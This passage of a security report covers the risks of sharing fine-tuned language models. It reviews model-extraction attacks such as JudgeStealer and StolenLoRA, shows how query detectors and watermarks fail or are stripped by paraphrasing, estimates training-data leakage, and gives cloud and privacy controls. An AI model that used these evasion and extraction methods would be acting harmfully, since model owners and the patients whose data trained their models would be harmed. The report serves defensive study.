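| LoRD | By repeatedly comparing the target's answers with the substitute's | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
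| GAD | To fool another model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The more elaborate methods did little better than SeqKD, which anyone who can fine-tune a model could use. Model Leeching's substitute was as accurate as any other but wrote very differently from the target, so a single metric isn't enough to judge a copy.

These results don't show how much the attacks copied, because the benchmark gives no score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before the extra training. That model could already answer many of the test questions. With SeqKD, accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Accuracy barely changed with a hundred times as many queries, so most of it probably came from the starting model.

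More queries sometimes made the copy worse. At 10,000 queries, similarity under SeqKD fell to 0.139 and nearly half of the four-word sequences were repeats. Model Leeching's accuracy fell from 61.7% at 100 queries to 56.3%. An owner therefore can't tell from the number of queries how much a recipient has copied.

### Copying one specialised ability

A fine-tuned model is usually valuable for one skill that the base model lacks, so attacks on a single skill are more relevant to the model's owner. Sun and colleagues developed JudgeStealer, an attack that copies a model's ability to judge other models' answers. Companies use such judges to compare AI systems, train them and filter harmful content.

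The attacker asks the judge to score answers from 1 to 10. If three answers to one question score 8, 6 and 5, the attacker also knows which answer wins each pairwise comparison and how the judge would probably rank all three. The attacker can train the substitute on these comparisons and rankings without paying for more queries. JudgeStealer also favours inputs that differ from earlier ones, inputs for which the substitute's predictions are uncertain, and inputs that expose biases such as a preference for long answers.

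A substitute model with 1.7 billion weights, trained using 600 queries to GPT-5.4, gave the same score as the original 38% of the time on one set of prompts. It came within one point 59% of the time and chose the same winner in 77% of comparisons. A complete run, including training, took about 66 minutes on a powerful server. Larger substitutes did better, and one with 32 billion weights chose the same winner in about 90% of comparisons.

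The paper's headline figure of 73.3% for scoring counts any score within one point as correct. That is a loose standard on a 10-point scale, since a substitute that always answered 7 would be right whenever the judge gave 6, 7 or 8. The best rate of exact matches was 54%, against the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparisons are better evidence of copying. A simpler attack, which chose inputs at random and asked for scores, comparisons and rankings separately, reached only 56% agreement on comparisons in the GPT-5.4 test. JudgeStealer still reached 76% when it chose inputs at random, so its usual way of choosing them explains little of the gap. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the simpler attack did slightly better than JudgeStealer on the same prompts, at 79% to 76%.

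### Copying what an adapter does

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack aimed specifically at adapters. The paper tests it on image classifiers, such as a model that identifies 200 species of bird, not on language models. The attacker knows the names of the classes and has a language model write varied descriptions of each. An image generator turns these into pictures, which the attacker uses to query the target. In the more selective version, the attacker queries the target only with pictures that the substitute model is unsure about or assigns to the wrong class.

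After 10,000 queries, a substitute for a model that recognises indoor scenes was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the target. The paper's headline success rate of 96.6% is the first figure divided by the second, and it was the best result when the attacker used the same base model as the owner. With a different base model, the best success rate was 76.1%, and the selective version scored as low as 48.9% on another dataset. The paper's abstract wrongly suggests that the 96.6% also applies with different base models.

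Telling recipients which base model is behind a service therefore makes copying easier, at least for image classifiers. Keeping the base model's weights private may not help much, because a recipient could fine-tune the same base model through the same cloud provider. Returning less information makes copying somewhat harder. When the bird classifier returned only the species name, without probabilities, one substitute's accuracy fell from 75% to 67%.

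Wang and colleagues also tested a defence against copying. The owner trains two adapters that perform the task equally well but whose outputs differ as much as possible, then answers each query with one of them at random. On the bird classifier, this cut an older attack's accuracy from about 71% to 21%, but the selective version of StolenLoRA lost only about 10 percentage points with the same base model.

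It isn't clear how far these results carry over to language models, because a chatbot's answers aren't limited to a short list of names, as a classifier's are. The attacker's generated pictures also came with labels, so some of the substitute's accuracy may have come from those labels rather than from the target.

### Ten defences

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested ten defences against the SeqKD and QEDKS attacks, and most of those defences against SODA. Each attack had 1,000 queries to the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and its substitute model started as Qwen2.5-7B. No defence worked reliably against every attack.

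| Defence | What the owner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Looks for unusual batches of queries | Caught every QEDKS batch and no SeqKD batch |
| SEAT | Looks for unusual batches of queries | Caught every QEDKS batch and 5% of SeqKD batches |
| PRADA | Looks for unusual batches of queries | Caught no QEDKS batch and 5% of SeqKD batches; flagged a quarter of ordinary ones |
| ADS | Changes answers so that a substitute learns less | Accuracy fell 3.5 points for QEDKS and 0.8 for SeqKD, but rose for SODA |
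| DOGe | Changes answers so that a substitute learns less | Accuracy fell 1.1 points for SeqKD but rose for QEDKS |
| Trace Rewriting | Changes answers so that a substitute learns less | Accuracy fell 0.3 to 0.8 points for all three |
| ADFP | Hides a statistical mark that a substitute should inherit | Found no convincing mark in any substitute |
| GINSEW | Hides a statistical mark that a substitute should inherit | The signal rose for QEDKS but fell for SODA |
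| Radioactivity | Hides a statistical mark that a substitute should inherit | Never gave clearly stronger evidence when the answers had the mark |
| DuFFin | Compares a suspect model's answers with the owner's | Usually ranked copies below models that weren't copies |

The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only four held-out batches of ordinary queries. PRADA's rate of a quarter means it wrongly flagged one of the four.

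### Spotting extraction in the queries

The MMD detector had done much better four months earlier, when Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, introduced it. Two of them also worked on the benchmark. The detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of new queries with a batch of past ordinary ones:

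score = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the ordinary batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.61, the score is 0 and the batches look alike. If an attacker's template questions raise the first average to 0.75 and lower the last to 0.55, the score is 0.25. The detector raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing ordinary batches with each other.

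When queries were grouped into batches of 1,500, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 94% of batches in which 10% of the queries were part of the attack, but only 59% when 5% were. The stock of past queries also has to be free of attack queries. When the researchers replaced 5% of it with attack queries, the detector flagged 63% of ordinary batches.

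The detector likely missed SeqKD because SeqKD draws on real conversations, so its queries resemble ordinary ones, while QEDKS generates hundreds of similar questions from templates. The benchmark's batches of only 50 queries probably don't explain the miss, since smaller batches in the June tests mainly hurt the detection of diluted attacks.

This is a serious weakness when the attacker is an authorised recipient. A partner that runs the owner's model in its own product can save the answers to its customers' questions and later train a substitute on them. Its queries would look ordinary because they come from real customers. Small attacks are also hard to catch, since JudgeStealer's 600 queries wouldn't fill one batch of 1,500 from a single account.

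### Making the answers less useful

An owner can also try to waste the attacker's queries. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) presents Knowledge Trap, a defence against attacks that, like QEDKS, base their next questions on earlier answers. Knowledge Trap gives each session a suspicion score based on the length of its queries, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the querying has gone on. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence mentioning a decoy topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to each answer. The decoys are accurate but useless for the attacker's purpose, and each leads to at least three more.

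Dai and Dong protected GPT-4.1 in this way and tested it with medical, financial and legal questions. After 500 queries, average agreement between the substitute and GPT-4.1 was still 37.8%, compared with 44.0% without the defence. The defence had almost no effect on attackers who chose questions without using earlier answers, and an attacker who spread the 500 queries over 20 sessions lost only 1.1 points on medical questions.

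None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the decoys. Heavy but legitimate users came closer: 95% of them scored 0.57 or lower, against a threshold of 0.6. A partner's software that sends long technical questions all day could be in this group. If it crossed the threshold, it could pass decoy remarks about medieval medicine on to customers.

Changing the answers is no more dependable. The benchmark's results for ADS and DOGe suggest that a change that disrupts one kind of training can leave another unaffected. When Sun and colleagues tested a DOGe-based defence against JudgeStealer, it lowered the substitute's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

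### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner could use hidden marks to accuse someone of copying a model after the fact, though the marks don't prevent the copying. The owner makes the model slightly favour certain words in its answers, then checks whether the suspect model favours them too. The main danger is a false accusation. In the benchmark, Radioactivity reported odds of about 1 in 40 million that a QEDKS substitute's word choices were due to chance, and almost the same odds for a substitute trained on answers without the mark. An owner who relied on that test could therefore accuse a recipient whose model was never trained on marked answers.

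JudgeStealer's substitutes didn't inherit a detectable mark either. Sun and colleagues marked a judge's answers strongly enough for the judge to score 6.9 on a test where 4 counts as proof, but the substitutes scored about −0.2. This is probably because JudgeStealer trains them mainly on the judge's numerical scores, which leave almost no word choices to carry the mark.

DuFFin gives the suspect model and the owner's model the same multiple-choice questions and counts matching answers, so the owner doesn't have to mark the model. In the benchmark, real copies matched the target on 25% to 47% of questions, while models that weren't copies matched it on 28% to 71%. The comparison was hard because three of the four models that weren't copies came from the same Qwen family as the target.

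The benchmark also tested two adaptive attacks, where the attacker rewrites the answers before training to remove any mark. One paraphrases them with a program called DIPPER, and the other translates them from English into French and back. Both weakened the evidence Radioactivity found in a SeqKD substitute, but that evidence was already too weak to prove anything, and the other two methods had left no clear mark to remove.

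Rewriting Radioactivity's marked answers hurt the attacker's results. Similarity to the target fell from 0.377 to 0.173 after paraphrasing and to 0.088 after translation, and translation also cut accuracy from 58% to 49%. The marks survived ordinary training so poorly that an attacker would have had little reason to rewrite the answers.

### Training data in the answers

A recipient may learn about the owner's data without training a substitute model. AWS warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat its training data. If an application must not reveal any of that data, AWS tells the customer to filter out confidential material before training. A customer that has already trained on such material should delete the model, clean the data and train again. If it has shared the model, it also has to get the recipients to delete their copies.

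AWS gives no figure for how often this repetition happens. The rate depends on the questions and on how often a detail appeared in training. The secrets that Tan and colleagues planted allow a rough estimate. If an eight-digit number appeared once in training, a model that picks its answers according to their probabilities would give the right number about once in 4 million attempts. If the number appeared 16 times, the model would get it right about once in six attempts.

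In the second case, a recipient who asked the same question 30 times could expect to see the right number about five times. The right number would probably stand out, unless the model also favoured a wrong one. This estimate assumes that the average applies to every secret and that the recipient knows what to ask.

Rates can be much higher if someone has tampered with the base model, as in the attack Zhang and colleagues tested, but their results don't apply to ordinary base models.

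A recipient can also test whether a document was in the training data by sending the first half and asking the model to continue. If the model completes a private letter word for word, the letter was almost certainly in the training data, but a failed completion reveals little. The more sensitive test by Ilić and colleagues won't work on a service that returns only text, because it needs the model's probabilities.

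Extraction can also spread private details. If some answers contain a customer's name and policy number, a substitute model trained on those answers may memorise both, and deleting the owner's model would not remove them from the substitute.

### How querying compares with having the files

Someone with access to the files can copy a 7-billion-parameter model in minutes and get exactly the model the owner trained, including abilities nobody thought to test. Someone with only query access has to choose inputs, pay for hundreds or thousands of answers and train a substitute on them. The substitute imitates some of the original's behaviour, and much of this work has to be repeated for each further skill.

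Copying a model for a narrow task takes few queries and little time. JudgeStealer needed 600 queries and about an hour, and its small substitute picked the same winner as GPT-5.4 in about three out of four comparisons. A competitor might accept that for filtering content, but an insurer's rival would hardly want a claims model that disagreed with the original on about a quarter of decisions.

Training data is much harder to extract through queries than from the model's files. A person with the files can run millions of attempts on their own machines, read every output probability and compare the model with its base model, without the owner knowing. A recipient with query access pays for each attempt, and the owner can log the queries, limit their number and end access before the recipient has enough answers. Ending access doesn't affect a substitute model that the recipient has already trained.

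## Which controls reduce the risk, and what does each leave open?

Most of the leaks researchers have demonstrated relied on a person or program that had more access than the work required. Owners can remove much of that excess access with ordinary settings, but many of those settings cover storage buckets and not the models themselves.

### Separate accounts and narrow rights

A sensitive model should have its own account, because many permissions apply to everything in an account. On Google Cloud, the permission that lets a recipient copy one model covers the whole project, and the service agents that Unit 42 took over could read every bucket in the project. If the project holds only one model and its files, neither problem exposes any other model. Google probably keeps the models separate on its side too, since Unit 42 found that it tunes a project's models in a tenant project reserved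 for that project. Models from public hubs need a separate test account with nothing valuable in it, in case one is malicious.

Separate accounts don't protect against flaws that let other customers in, like those at SAP and Replicate. They also increase sharing, because every team that uses an isolated model needs access from outside its account.

Within the account, few people should be able to deploy models, run training code or change who has access. On Google Cloud, the permissions to restrict are `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy`, `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, `aiplatform.models.export` and `aiplatform.endpoints.setIamPolicy`, which lets someone give others access to an endpoint. On Bedrock, they are `bedrock:PutResourcePolicy`, `bedrock:CreateModelCopyJob` and `ram:CreateResourceShare`.

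A recipient that only queries a model needs none of these. Google Cloud suggests a custom role that contains only `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`, assigned on a single endpoint, whereas its ready-made roles apply to the whole project. AWS's advice is less consistent. A sample policy on its security blog allows a role only to query one named model. But an AWS support article on using Bedrock from another account tells the administrator to give the role `AmazonBedrockFullAccess`, which would also let a partner delete the owner's models.

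### Rules for a whole organisation

A colleague can later weaken a careful bucket policy, so AWS lets an organisation's administrators set limits that account administrators can't override. Service control policies limit what the organisation's own users and roles may do, while resource control policies limit what anyone, including outsiders, may do with the organisation's resources.

AWS publishes a sample service control policy that stops users from creating or changing a Resource Access Manager share if it would admit outside accounts. This matters for SageMaker model groups, which customers can share outside their organisation, and for SageMaker pipelines and model cards (documents that describe a model). It adds nothing for Bedrock custom models, which customers can share only inside the organisation. A second sample policy stops users from accepting invitations from outside. Neither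 affects bucket policies, because those don't go through Resource Access Manager.

A resource control policy closes that gap. This one keeps outsiders from reading files, decrypting with keys or assuming roles:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "KeepOutsidersOut",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "kms:Decrypt", "sts:AssumeRole"],
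    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-a1b2c3d4e5"},
      "BoolIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The first condition matches callers from outside organisation o-a1b2c3d4e5. The second exempts AWS's own services, which have no organisation ID and would otherwise lose access to the customer's buckets. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a guide from the security vendor Native, recommends also checking `aws:SourceOrgID`, so that a service gets access only when it acts for an account in the organisation. A denial overrides every permission, so a bucket policy can't give an outside account access while this rule is in place.

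AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists the services that RCPs support, including storage, keys, container images and the service that issues temporary credentials, but not Bedrock or SageMaker. When Native checked on 11 August 2026, the list had 44 entries and still included neither. The rule on `sts:AssumeRole` partly fills this gap, because outsiders usually query a Bedrock model by assuming a role in the owner's account.

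Resource control policies don't apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer, or to the organisation's management account, so no model should be kept in that account. The policies also block sharing the owner wants, so each outside partner needs an exception, which administrators have to remember to remove.

Google Cloud administrators can use domain restricted sharing to limit which organisations' identities may receive roles, and Azure administrators can limit guests from other tenants. On Google Cloud, an owner should test whether the restriction also stops another organisation's service agent, because that agent copies the models.

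### Tools that find open resources

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer looks for resources that outsiders can reach. It translates policies into logical statements and determines whether any outside identity could satisfy them, so it can find access that nobody has used yet. This search is free and covers buckets, keys, container image repositories and roles that outsiders can assume, but not Bedrock custom models or SageMaker model groups. To find shares of those models or groups, the owner has to check the list in Resource Access Manager.

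| Resource | Rule against outside shares | Resource control policy | Access Analyzer's external search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock custom model | Not needed, as Bedrock allows no sharing outside the organisation | No | No |
| SageMaker model group | Yes, for shares made through Resource Access Manager | No | No |
| Bucket that holds weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer managed key | No | Yes | Yes |
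| Container image repository | No | Yes | Yes |
| Role that outsiders can assume | No | Yes | Yes |

The owner must set Access Analyzer to trust either one account or the whole organisation. If it trusts the organisation, it does not report a research bucket that is open to every role in the production account. For an account that holds a sensitive model, trusting only that account is the better choice. The search for external access also covers only the Region where the owner set it up, and it can take from 30 minutes to a day to detect a change.

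A paid search lists which of the organisation's own users and roles can reach a chosen bucket. Another finds access keys and permissions that nobody has used for a while. GitGuardian found that leaked keys often still work years later, and deleting unused keys would remove some of them.

### Logs of copies, queries and key use

AWS records activity in CloudTrail, whose default settings cover Bedrock copy jobs, policy changes and most queries, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. An entry includes the caller, the IP address, the time and, for a query, the model. The defaults don't cover reads of files in S3 buckets, which are numerous and cost extra to log. This is a serious gap for an owner that shares model files, because a thief could download the weights without leaving an entry. The owner should turn on this logging at least for the bucket that holds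 the weights.

A recipient starts a Bedrock copy job in its own account, so the job probably appears only in the recipient's log. If the owner encrypted the model with a customer managed key, the recipient's role has to use that key to decrypt the model, and the owner should see the decryption in its own log.

The sample log entries for queries don't include the questions or answers. An owner can use them to spot a sudden burst of queries, but has to record the text separately to look for signs of extraction. A streamed answer (one that arrives piece by piece) produces two entries, so the number of entries can exceed the number of queries. The second entry gives the number of tokens, which shows how much text the recipient has collected.

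In June 2026, AWS also extended AWS Config, which records changes to resources' settings, to nine more resource types, including some from Bedrock and SageMaker (AWS, 2026). An owner should check that it records changes to custom models before relying on it.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal a detail that was never in its training data, so AWS's advice to filter out confidential material before training is sound. Unlike a permission, filtering still protects patients or customers after someone has downloaded the weights.

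Filters miss some identifying details, however. If 50,000 letters contain 400,000 names, birth dates and patient numbers, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 4,000. Models memorise repeated details best, so the owner should also delete duplicate letters and search for recurring numbers. Removing names may still not be enough, because a rare disease, a job and a village can together identify a patient. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which simple anonymisation gave too little protection.

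To test what still leaks, an owner can plant invented patient numbers among the real letters, as Tan and colleagues did with personnel records, and measure how readily the trained model produces them.

### Differentially private fine-tuning

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. In the definition that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

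Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no influence. A larger ε permits more influence, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

The training program calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the model. No single example can move the weights far, and the noise hides much of the movement that remains.

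The definition limits how well membership inference can work. If a test wrongly flags 1% of the letters that weren't in the training data, it can correctly flag at most about e^ε × 1% of those that were. That is 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 6 the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee offers practically no protection against such a test. Without differential privacy, the test by Ilić and colleagues found nearly all the training texts of a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 model.

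The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever a recipient later does with the weights, as long as the recipient doesn't use the original data again. But it usually applies to each record rather than each person. If a patient has ten letters in the data, a model trained at ε = 2 gives that patient a weaker guarantee of ε = 20, unless the owner treats all ten letters as one record.

Private training can severely reduce accuracy. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with a billion weights to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They measured micro-F1, which combines the share of the model's codes that were right with the share of the right codes it found. Ordinary LoRA training scored 0.52. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the best private model scored 0.26 at ε = 2, 0.29 at ε = 4 and 0.33 at ε = 6. The best method at ε = 4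 and ε = 6 was to train two larger models privately and use them to teach the small one, which took 38 to 49 hours instead of 3.

Dufour and Duncan also ran a membership test on every model. It scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the private models, where 0.5 is chance. The test may have been too weak to find much, since it reached only 0.57 on the ordinary LoRA model.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then had it write articles on the same subjects and checked each claim. For articles about AI, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The base model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain. The drop at ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant, but the privacy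 bound at that setting is a factor of e^16, or about 9 million, which guarantees very little. For science articles, the share of correct claims fell from 56.1% to about 53.5% at both settings.

The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn rather than leaving it out, which is a serious fault in a model that summarises medical notes. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that choosing which parts of the model receive the noisy updates gives better results at the same level of privacy, so the loss in quality may shrink.

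### Running weights that the recipient can't read

A recipient may have to run the weights on its own machines, for example because its customers don't allow their data to leave its account. Confidential computing should let the recipient run the weights without being able to read them. The processor runs the model in a protected area of memory, encrypts everything there with a key that stays in the chip, and keeps out even the machine's administrator.

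The owner needs proof that the machine really works this way before it hands over the key to the weights. The process that provides this proof is called attestation:

1. The owner gives the recipient the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a key service.
2. The recipient's machine starts an agreed program in the protected area. The processor computes a hash of the program, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
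3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected area. The signature traces back to a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the owner approved.
5. If both are correct, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report. Only the program in the protected area can open it and decrypt the weights.

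The owner has to inspect the program carefully before approving it, because an approved program that saves the weights to an ordinary disk would pass these checks. The recipient can also still query the model and train a substitute on its answers.

Physical attacks have weakened the guarantee. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a device that sits between a machine's memory modules and their slots. They exploit the fact that current processors always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted text, which reveals patterns in the data. Fixing this requires new hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists a third memory attack from 2025, BadRAM.

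According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can recover a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. Someone with that key could presumably forge the report in step 3, and the owner's key service would then release the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

These attacks require someone to open the machine, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist them better. If the recipient runs the model in its own server room, the people the owner wants to keep out can install the device. On a machine rented from a large cloud provider, the recipient's staff can't touch the hardware, but the owner has to trust the provider's security. An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the program but not the building, so the owner has to establish the location some other way.

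*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so a locked building doesn't prevent it. An owner can reduce this risk by rejecting reports from Milan chips in step 4.

### Tracing a leaked copy

If a copy of the model turns up elsewhere, the owner may want to prove where it came from using a fingerprint, a feature that identifies one particular model. The owner can plant one by training the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions. If there are ten questions and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each odd answer, the chance that it gives three or more is about 1 in 8 million. The owner should still try the questions on models known to be unrelated, because the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues showed how badly a calculated probability can mislead.

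An owner can plant different questions in each recipient's copy to find out whose copy leaked. This doesn't work if the thief keeps the model private, because the owner has to query the leaked copy.

A planted answer is less certain to survive further fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' tampered base models are indirect evidence that it can, since their response to a secret instruction survived later fine-tuning. But that training also covered the questions, which probably helped preserve the behaviour, and nobody was trying to remove it. A thief who suspected a fingerprint could train the model on unusual questions until the odd answers disappeared. Two recipients could also compare their copies to see where they differ.

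An owner that obtains the suspect model's files, perhaps through a court, can compare its weights with their own. Light fine-tuning of a copied model should leave much of the owner's change in place. The comparison has to exclude the base model's weights, because every model built on the same base shares them. Neither this comparison nor the secret questions help against a substitute trained on the model's answers, which contains none of the owner's weights and may not have been trained on the secret questions.

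### A hospital group shares a model

Suppose a hospital group has fine-tuned a Llama model with LoRA to summarise patient letters. It trained the model in an AWS research account and now needs it in its production account in the same organisation. An outside supplier also wants to use the model in the booking software it sells to the group.

The production account should get a managed copy. Bedrock's sharing feature doesn't support Llama models, so the production team needs access to the files in the research account's bucket until it has imported them. The supplier should get query access, because it needs only summaries. Llama is public, so even the adapter file would give the supplier the whole model and a way to test whether individual patients' letters were in the training data.

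The group would probably decide against differential privacy, because clinicians need accurate summaries and the measured losses are large. It should reconsider if the supplier ever insists on having the files. Otherwise, it could use these settings:

1. **Training data.** Filter the letters, delete duplicates and plant some invented patient numbers. Measure how readily the model produces those numbers before anyone outside the research team uses it.
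2. **Research account.** Keep only this project there, with the letters and the weights in separate buckets under separate keys. Save the weights as safetensors.
3. **Import.** Let one role in the production account read one folder and decrypt with one key, only through S3 (`kms:ViaService`). Add the confused-deputy conditions to the role's trust policy. Remove the bucket and key permissions as soon as the import works.
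4. **Supplier's access.** Create a role in the production account that can query this model and do nothing else. Let only the supplier's named role assume it, and require the external ID that the supplier has assigned to the group.
5. **Organisation-wide rules.** Block outside shares, and block outsiders from reading files, using keys or assuming roles. Make one exception, for the supplier's role when it assumes the query role.
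6. **Monitoring.** Run Access Analyzer in every Region the group uses, trusting only the account it runs in. Log file reads in the research bucket, save the supplier's queries, and set an alert for unusual volumes.
7. **Contract.** Forbid the supplier to train models on the answers or give others access, and require it to delete saved answers when the contract ends.

Administrators in the production account can copy the weights while the import permission is active, and the group has to grant that permission again for every new version of the model.

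Someone who steals the supplier's credentials can query the model until the group notices, but cannot download it. The supplier could also train a substitute model on the summaries it receives. A detector would probably miss this, so the contract is the only safeguard.

Some identifying details will have slipped past the filter, and one could appear in a summary. If one did, the group would have to replace the model in both accounts with one trained on cleaned letters and ask the supplier to delete any saved answers containing the details. The group should also check whether the supplier can request token probabilities, which could let it test whether a particular letter was in the training data. If it can, the group should route the supplier's requests through its own program, which would return only the summary.

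None of these settings would stop another AWS customer from using a flaw in Bedrock to reach the production copy. The group can limit the damage only by leaving sensitive data out of the training data.
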